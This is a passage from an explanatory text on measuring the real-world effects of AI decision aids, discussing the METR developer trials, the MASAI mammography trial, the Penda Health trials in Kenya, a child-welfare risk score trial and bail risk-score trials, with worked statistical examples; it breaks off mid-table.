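Blinding in Kano was imperfect. After reading both plans, physicians guessed which one was assisted, and they were right for 50% of patients, wrong for 36% and unsure about the rest. They found errors 3.8 points less often in a plan they believed was assisted, although the worry had been that physicians who disliked AI would mark such plans down. Since right guesses outnumbered wrong ones by 14 points, this favouritism could account for 0.14 × 3.8, or about 0.5 points, of the 0.9-point improvement. When Abaluck and colleagues adjusted for the guesses, the improvement fell to 0.4 points.

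Adjusting for physicians' guesses about which plan was assisted may remove part of a real benefit, since a physician may have guessed that a plan was assisted because it seemed better. Either way, there is no sign that the imperfect blinding hid a large improvement.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The health workers' approval and the physicians' ratings are in different units, so they can't show how far the workers overestimated the benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that directly compared software developers' beliefs about AI's benefit with its measured effect. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average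 of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for that task.

| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
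| Measured | +19% |

The interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even after weeks of using the tools, the developers wrongly believed that the tools sped them up.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. A health worker who revises a plan likewise never finds out whether the old one would have been better for the patient.

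The measured times were also self-reported, and the developers knew when they were using AI. If their optimism affected the times they reported, it probably made AI look faster, so it is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings to see whether developers were following the rules and found only three breaches.

The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, used on large projects the developers knew very well. It is weak evidence about the much stronger tools of late 2026. A follow-up published in February 2026 (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% among 10 developers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9%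 increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Other professions may face the same problem once experts depend on a model, so the expert-alone baseline is easier to measure early.

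One way around the problem is to compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, for the same programming task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, but the pilot therefore can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

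Self-reported gains have since grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The true gains may well be large by now, but the only direct comparison of users' beliefs with measurements in METR's trials found an error of about 40 percentage points. Users' reports are better evidence of whether a model is pleasant to use, or where it gets in the way, than of how much it improves their work.

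### A procedure for blinded judging

A county that wanted to compare its screeners' decisions with and without the risk score could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the judges, and write down whose verdict will be the main result. Someone who has met the family is valuable, but investigators meet only the families whose referrals somebody chose to investigate. For the others, the county needs a panel that reads the file.
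2. Collect every referral on which the assisted and unassisted decisions differ. Add some on which the two decisions match, so that judges don't assume one of them must be wrong.
3. Have somebody who will not be judging put both decisions and the reasons for them into the same format. This person removes times, mentions of the score and any other clue to which came first.
4. Ask each judge to read the file and record a decision of their own before seeing either of the screeners'. Settle in advance whether judges will know what happened to the family later. A judge who knows that a child came to harm may condemn a decision that was reasonable at the time.
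5. Let a computer choose the order at random for each referral, and check its work early. If the unassisted decision comes first in all of the first ten, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 1,000, and the software is probably at fault.
6. Have the judge rate the first decision before opening the second. Ask what is missing, what is unnecessary and how much harm would follow, on a scale with worked examples. Then ask which decision is better, and allow a tie.
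7. Give each referral to at least two judges who do not confer. Publish each group's results separately as well as how often they agreed, because an average could hide a split like the one in Kano.
8. Once the ratings are final, ask the judges to guess which decision was assisted and to say what gave it away.
9. Read the cases on which the judges disagree most. They may have different facts, or they may have the same facts and different views about what the service should be trying to do.

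## Testing the model in live work

The physicians in Kano compared two plans for each patient, but the clinics carried out neither, so the study could not show which plan would have left the patient healthier. Finding that out requires acting on the decisions, as experts do in a **live randomised trial**. Researchers randomly choose which real cases get the model, then track what happens to the people affected.

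### What a live trial adds to a reader study

In live work, a team with ten minutes to decide may never open the model's output, or may read it after making up its mind. The result of a live trial reflects these failures, while a reader study misses them because every expert sees the output and has time to think about it. In a live trial, researchers can also measure things they can't measure from past cases, such as how much work the model saves and whether patients recover.

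To keep the comparison fair, researchers use an **intention-to-treat** analysis, which counts each case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if nobody looked at the model's output. If a county counted only the families whose score somebody opened, and teams opened it mainly for families they were worried about, the score would appear to cause harm. The drawback is that the analysis measures the effect of offering the model, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose teams open the score for 73% of families, and offering it prevents 5 injuries per 1,000 families overall. If an unopened score changes nothing, the score prevents about 7 injuries per 1,000 families whose score is opened.

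A live trial also needs many more cases than a paired comparison, because each case gets only one decision. Rare outcomes require even more. If 2% of patients get worse after a visit and a model could prevent a quarter of those cases, a trial needs about 21,600 patients to have 80% power.

### Cases, experts or sites

Researchers have to decide what chance will assign.

| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main problem |
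|---|---|---|
| Cases, such as families or patients | Needs the fewest cases | The same expert works with and without the model |
| Experts | Each expert works in only one way | Experts differ, so the trial needs more cases |
| Sites, such as whole clinics | Colleagues in different groups rarely meet | There are usually few sites, and they differ a lot |

In a trial that randomises cases, an expert may decide some cases with the model and others without it. She may apply what she learns from the model to the cases she decides without it, just as readers in a crossover study may remember its advice. Her decisions without the model then improve, and the trial underestimates the benefit. If she instead comes to depend on the model and does worse without it, the trial will exaggerate the benefit.

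The error-warning system at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya provides evidence of such learning. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the system's first check produced a serious ("red") warning in 45% of visits at the start of the study. By the end, this rate had fallen to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings but had stayed at 45–50% among colleagues for whom the system ran silently. The clinicians who saw the warnings had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If they had used the system for only half their patients, the other half would have benefited somewhat too.

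Randomising experts reduces this problem but makes the trial larger. Some clinicians make more mistakes than others, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients who each see a different one. The **design effect** is the number of times larger a trial must be to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of cases per expert, and *ρ*, the **intraclass correlation**, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study at Penda. The researchers planned for about 100 clinicians with 90 patients each and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a *ρ* of 0.006. Even with that small correlation, 9,000 patients provide only as much information as 6,000 independent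 ones.

Each additional patient per clinician adds less information. At this *ρ*, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than about 178 independent patients, so it is better to recruit more clinicians. Randomising Penda's 16 clinics would have been much less efficient. With about 560 patients per clinic and the same *ρ*, the design effect would be about 4.2, and the 9,000 patients would provide as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

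Cases can form clusters too. A child-welfare team makes one decision for all the children in a home, so Grimon and Mills randomised households in their trial of a risk score and kept each household in the same group after any new reports. They describe another trial that randomised teams by day, in which a family in the comparison group on Monday could get the score after a new report on Thursday. Families with many reports were therefore more likely to get the score at some point.

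### A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Two readers find more cancers than one, but radiologists are scarce. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the MASAI trial, which tested a way to save some of the radiologists' time. AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9, about 92% of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

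In the trial, a computer randomly assigned each mammogram to a group after a radiographer had taken it, so neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group she was in. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This prevented the best readers from choosing one group, but radiologists could still apply what they had learned from the AI when reading without it.

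Because a single reader might have missed more cancers, the researchers planned a check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Throughout the trial, they also monitored how many women the radiologists called back for further tests, because a fall could mean they were missing cancers. At the check, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the AI group had needed 44% fewer readings. For one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour, that would save about 4.6 months of work.

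The main outcome was the rate of **interval cancers**, which are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Some grow quickly between screenings, and others are already visible on the mammogram but radiologists miss them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

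### How to show that something is no worse

AI that nearly halves the reading work may be worth having even if it finds no more cancers. The researchers therefore designed MASAI as a **non-inferiority trial**, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. At the comparison group's rate, that would be an increase from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000 women, or about one extra case for every 2,800.

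Researchers compare the margin with the end of the interval that is worst for the new method. In MASAI this was a ratio of 1.18, an 18% increase, which was within the margin, so the AI workflow passed. The other rows in this table are invented.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | The new method is better |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | It is no worse by the margin, and may be better or slightly worse |
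| 1.02 to 1.15 | It is worse, but by less than the margin |
| 0.49 to 1.59 | The trial can't tell |
| 1.25 to 1.70 | It is worse by more than the margin |

A trial a quarter of MASAI's size with the same ratio of 0.88 would have given a confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.59. The difference between its groups would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that the new method is no worse, because the data would also be compatible with 59% more interval cancers.

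The margin is a value judgment, like the loss ratio. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' work. Someone who would accept only 10% more interval cancers should consider MASAI inconclusive.

Careless practice can also help a worse method pass, because anything that makes the two groups more alike hides some of the harm. Software failures were not a serious problem in MASAI. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software left only 306 mammograms unscored, and radiologists read those in the usual way. Carry-over between the radiologists' sessions is harder to rule out.

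### The 12% reduction in the news

In a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the comparison group 93, a reduction of 12%. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two workflows were equally good, about 41% of such trials would still show a gap at least this large. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, however, announced 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist described the reduction as a clinically relevant improvement that AI provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, a trial would need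 about 1.2 million women.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening is better. In this trial, sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

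Doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers of women with cancer in each. Some of the extra 65 cancers would probably have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, but MASAI did not measure deaths.

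MASAI also tested a whole workflow, not just the effect of showing radiologists an AI's output. The AI group differed from the comparison group in three ways: radiologists saw a score, they saw marks on some mammograms, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. The marks may have helped while losing the second reader did harm, but the trial can't separate these effects. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, neither group represents current practice. The trial took place at one reading centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so other hospitals may get different results.

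### Fewer errors in Kenyan medical records

Penda's first study, released in July 2025, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The company randomly gave its AI system to about half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%), or about 5.5 fewer visits with a diagnostic error per 100. They also made 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%).

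In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Clinicians with AI were leaving nearly as many red warnings unresolved as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians and told those with AI how often they resolved red warnings compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The later result therefore reflects both the system and the campaign to get clinicians to use it, and some of the gain may come from the extra attention.

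The benefit is also hard to judge from the records. The AI system read the clinicians' notes and asked for missing details, so a clinician could get a better rating by writing more without treating anyone differently. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in recording the patient's history and examination. Pairs of physicians rating the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would usually make a real difference look smaller, but it would not remove bias from a shared preference for fuller notes.

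Penda also phoned patients eight days later, but only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### A second trial that followed the patients

Agweyu and colleagues ran a more rigorous trial at Penda between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI system. Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was **treatment failure** within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who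 did not know the patient's group decided which reports counted as failures.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (the **odds ratio**), or 23% lower. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

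The physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings may partly reflect the AI's writing. The researchers found no clear improvement in more specific measures, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

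### How raw and adjusted figures can point opposite ways

Suppose two clinics take part in a trial, and treatment is four times as likely to fail for patients at clinic A as for those at clinic B.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

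The failure rate is a fifth lower with AI at each clinic. It is higher with AI overall because a larger share of the AI group's patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results across clinics.

The real trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Random assignment can easily produce such gaps when there are only about six clinicians per clinic and some see far more patients than others. The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Adjusting also for patients' age, diagnosis and other characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03.

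The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it removes some of this bad luck, but the raw figure is not very different once chance is considered. The raw odds ratio is 1.08, with an interval from about 0.81 to 1.43 even before allowing for clustering. Both the raw and adjusted intervals include a moderate benefit and no effect. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent. Since several reasonable adjustments may give different answers, researchers should choose one before they see the results.

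### No effect, too few events or the wrong outcome?

The AI system may have had little effect on patients. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Clinicians also often rejected the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the system during the earlier study, which ended at the same company four days before the trial began.

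The trial could also have missed a real benefit because there were only 196 treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than they expected, but the rate in the comparison group was 2%, the same rate they had planned for. The greater problem was that they had planned to detect a halving of the rate, which is a large effect to expect from any advice system. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with the same design effect would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions could need more than 100,000.

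Treatment failure within 14 days may also be a poor measure of good care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have illnesses that get better without treatment. A better plan changes little for them, and the benefits of treating high blood pressure take years to appear. Whether patients seek more care elsewhere can also be misleading. In Penda's first study, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate medicine did so, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted a drug they did not need and were satisfied when they got it.

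The small number of failures is enough to explain why the result was inconclusive, but it isn't evidence that the system works. The trial's results make both a halving of failures and a large increase unlikely. Penda can't yet assume that the system will make patients healthier. It may still find the system worthwhile, because the system cost about 4 US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. The researchers did not plan the antibiotic comparison in advance, so that saving needs confirmation.

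The two Kenyan studies show why researchers often rely on process measures. Physicians' ratings of 2,000 records showed a clear difference, while following more than 9,000 patients did not. But a process measure is a good substitute for an outcome only if other evidence shows that improving the process helps people. There is good reason to think that an infant with low oxygen levels benefits when a clinician remembers to give oxygen, but a fuller note about a cold may make no difference to the patient.

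### A risk score and children's hospital visits

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes directly in their trial of a child-welfare risk score in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months and randomized whether the teams that screen referrals could see each household's score. The researchers used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children, starting 30 days after the referral so that medical checks arranged by an investigator would not count as harm.

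They report in their paper's summary that injury admissions fell by 21%. The table shows this result and those for the other five outcomes they had planned to measure, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
| Emergency or other high-priority visit | 0.543 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
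| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | −71% to +40% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | −82% to +12% |

Each interval includes zero, so none of the six results is convincing on its own. All six suggest a benefit, but the measures overlap, because one visit for a broken arm can count as both an injury and a high-priority visit. When Grimon and Mills combined the six into an index of harm, the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.001 (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the agency removed from home during the trial than for the others.

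The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them. They tried several other ways and found similar benefits, though the p-value rose to 0.10 when they counted each visit only once. They also found that 60% fewer children were among the worst 1% on the index. This result was much clearer (p = 0.004), but they had not planned to look for it. Overall, the evidence favours the score, and a similar benefit in a second trial with the index fixed in advance would make the case much stronger.

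### How the teams used the score

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see it. Yet they did not investigate more families, and they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. If the county had judged the score by how often teams followed it, it would have concluded that the score made no difference.

The teams did seem to choose different families when they had the score. Among children they did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, although this could be chance (p ≈ 0.07). Among children they investigated, investigators found injuries in about 11% when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so they probably found more injuries because the teams had sent them to different children.

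Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more time to think about what had changed. Teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether a concern was new in their notes. The benefit came mostly in complicated referrals, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. But the score may also have simply reminded teams to look at the family's history, in which case the number itself mattered less. The trial did not test a reminder without a score, so it can't rule this out.

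The same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without a score, so they could have applied what they learned from the score to families without one. Grimon and Mills checked for this and found that the estimated benefit was similar in the first three quarters of the trial, and that families without a score did no worse on days when many others had one. These results are reassuring but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The workers also knew which families had no score and might have discussed them less carefully, though the length of discussions did not change significantly.

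The trial gives good reason to prefer teams with the score to teams without it, but it provides weaker evidence that teams with the score do better than the model alone. The law did not allow the county to test the model alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, teams with the score did better than the model alone when the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic. But this difference could have been due to chance, so their conclusion that people and the model together do better than either alone is only partly established.

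The results come from one county, where teams of about five people decide together. A single screener might use the same score differently. The records of hospital visits ended in June 2022, so they covered only a short period for children who entered the trial late. This probably made the benefit look smaller.

Hospital records were especially useful because they covered every child, whether or not the agency had investigated. In a trial of bail decisions, by contrast, researchers cannot observe whether defendants whom the judge keeps in jail would have returned to court.

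## Measuring errors when a decision hides its outcome

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge may have to choose between releasing the person before trial on a promise to return to court and requiring a deposit, called cash bail. If the judge accepts a promise and the person misses a hearing, the court can see that the decision was a mistake. If the judge sets bail, nobody learns whether the person would have come back without it, because some people can't pay and stay in jail, and those who do pay would lose money by missing court.

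When a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, researchers call the problem **selective labels**. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a student, when he helped a small-loans company test a model. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, D’Amour could check whether the borrower repaid, but if an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, he had no repayment record to check.

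### Why it misleads to look only at people the judge released

Below, "release" means release without bail. A miss is a released person who fails to appear in court, and a false alarm is a person assigned bail who would have appeared without it.

The share of released people who fail to appear in court is an incomplete measure of a judge's errors, because a judge can lower it by releasing fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 people and 160 fail to appear, a failure rate of 20%. If the judge released only the 100 safest and 5 failed to appear, the rate would drop to 5%, but 545 more people who would have returned to court would have to pay bail or stay in jail.

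Testing a model only on released people has a similar flaw, because a judge has already removed those who seemed risky. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data predicts outcomes only for the kind of person a judge releases. Its predictions may be wrong for everyone else.

Researchers can try to fill in the missing outcomes with statistical estimates, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every such method depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

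### How random assignment gets round the problem

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can measure the change in a judge's errors without filling in any missing outcomes. The researchers randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees a risk score, then count what happened in all the cases, including those with bail. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group.

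| | Released and returned | Released and failed to appear (miss) | Given bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 640 | 160 | 200 |
| With the score | 632 | 148 | 220 |

The score reduces misses by 12. The researchers can't see which of the people given bail are false alarms, but they can still work out how the number of false alarms changed. Let *N* be the number of people in a group who would return if released. Each of them is either correctly released or given bail, which is a false alarm. Subtracting the correct releases from *N* leaves *N* − 640 false alarms without the score and *N* − 632 with it. The groups were formed at random, so *N* should be about the same in both. It therefore cancels out, and false alarms rise by 8.

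The number of false alarms in each group is unknown, but the group with the score has 8 more than the group without it. Without the score, the number could be anything from 0 to 200.

The score therefore prevents 12 misses and adds 8 false alarms, which makes 4 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. If *r* is the loss ratio, which the court should have chosen before the trial, the change in total harm is

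change in misses − *r* × change in correct releases = −12 + 8*r*.

The advantage disappears when *r* is 1.5, which means a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss. D'Amour shows that evaluators can get the same answer from two figures they already use, the number of people released and the number of those who fail to appear. Here 20 fewer people are released and 12 fewer fail to appear, so 8 fewer people who would have returned are released.

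A real trial would also have to allow for chance. Researchers can do this by giving each case a score of 1 for a miss, −*r* for a correct release and 0 for bail, then comparing the two groups' averages. In the invented trial, with *r* equal to 1, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 fewer errors per 100 cases to 6 more. The trial would need about 550,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 4 errors per 1,000 cases, though adjusting for people's criminal records and other characteristics would reduce that number.

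### What the calculation assumes

The method requires that the score affect defendants only by changing the judge's decision about bail. This might not hold if a judge tells a defendant that the model predicts they won't come back to court, because the remark itself could change what the defendant does. Researchers don't need to know everything the judge knew to use the method.

Suppose instead that the judge releases the same 800 people as before but, because of the score, orders regular check-ins for some of them, and 10 more people return as a result. Misses fall by 10. Correct releases rise by 10, and the calculation counts that rise as 10 fewer false alarms. The calculated number of errors therefore falls by 20, even though no bail decision has changed.

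The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who applies lessons from the score to cases without it would break this assumption, as in other trials that randomise cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest during the study, so a judge could not remember someone's score from an earlier arrest in the trial.

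### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that they will miss court, be arrested for a new crime or be arrested for a violent one. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for release or cash bail.

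The computer produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw only about half of them. The counts come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of 1,891 first arrests in the trial's interim data.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, score recommends release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge releases, score recommends bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
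| Judge sets bail, score recommends release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge released 705 people in each group, about three quarters, so the score seems to have affected who got bail but not how many did. If the score had helped the judge identify risky people, misses and false alarms should both have fallen.

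The researchers found no significant change in either, whether they counted missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The trial may have been too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. The researchers also looked for the kinds of case in which showing the score would help most. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show the score only when all three ratings were high, which reduced errors by just one percentage point.

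The recommendation also covered supervision after release, which this analysis left out. If the score led to more supervision and so to better behaviour, the calculation probably made the score look better than it was, but it still showed no clear benefit.

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45% were released without bail when the court saw the score and 58% when it did not. But 28% of everyone in the group with the score were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed hearings, violent crimes, days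 in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself changed few people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay.

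### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No court in the trial decided cases by the score alone. The score's recommendations are on record for every case, but selective labels again make it hard to work out how many errors it would have made, because the courts' decisions hide some of the outcomes.

Suppose that in the invented group of 1,000 cases decided without the score, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 170. The judge released 120 people for whom the score recommended bail. Of these, 40 failed to appear and 80 returned, so following the score would have avoided 40 misses but added 80 false alarms, a net increase of 40 errors. The judge set bail for the other 50 people, for whom the score recommended release. Following the score would have removed 50 false alarms if all of them would have returned, or added 50 misses if none would have. Across all 170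 cases, following the score would therefore have led to somewhere between 10 fewer errors and 90 more.

The other group of 1,000 can narrow this range, because a judge who sees the score releases some people who would otherwise have got bail, and their outcomes become visible. Suppose the score recommends release for 730 people in each group:

| Score recommends release | Released and returned | Released and failed to appear | Given bail |
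|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 560 | 120 | 50 |
| Judge with the score | 575 | 125 | 30 |

At least 125 of the 730 people in the second group would fail to appear if released, and at least 575 would return. Since the groups are alike, the same should be true of the first group, so of its 50 people whose outcomes are unknown, at least 5 would fail to appear and at least 15 would return. This narrows the range to between no change and 60 more errors.

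A range like this can be enough to choose between the judge and the score. In this example, the score alone is worse than the judge whenever a false alarm is worse than a miss, whatever the 50 people would have done. In Dane County, after allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was better on missed hearings if a false alarm was at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss, and on violent crime if it was at least 0.35 times as bad. At lower ratios, the data could not show which was better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was better on any of the three outcomes.

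The main reason was that the score recommended bail too often, for 36% of people, while the judge alone set it for 25%. The result for violent crime is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 5% of people were arrested for a violent crime. Nearly all bail is therefore a false alarm by that measure, and releasing everybody would almost certainly have produced fewer errors than either the judge or the score. The recommendation was also meant to prevent missed hearings and other crimes, which this comparison doesn't count.

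The same test works for any other model that can produce a decision for each old case. The researchers gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It also produced more false alarms than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

### What if bail would have made no difference?

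So far, a decision has counted as right or wrong according to what the person would do if released. That can give a judge credit for useless bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, distinguish four types of defendant, shown here for missed hearings:

| Type | If released | If given bail |
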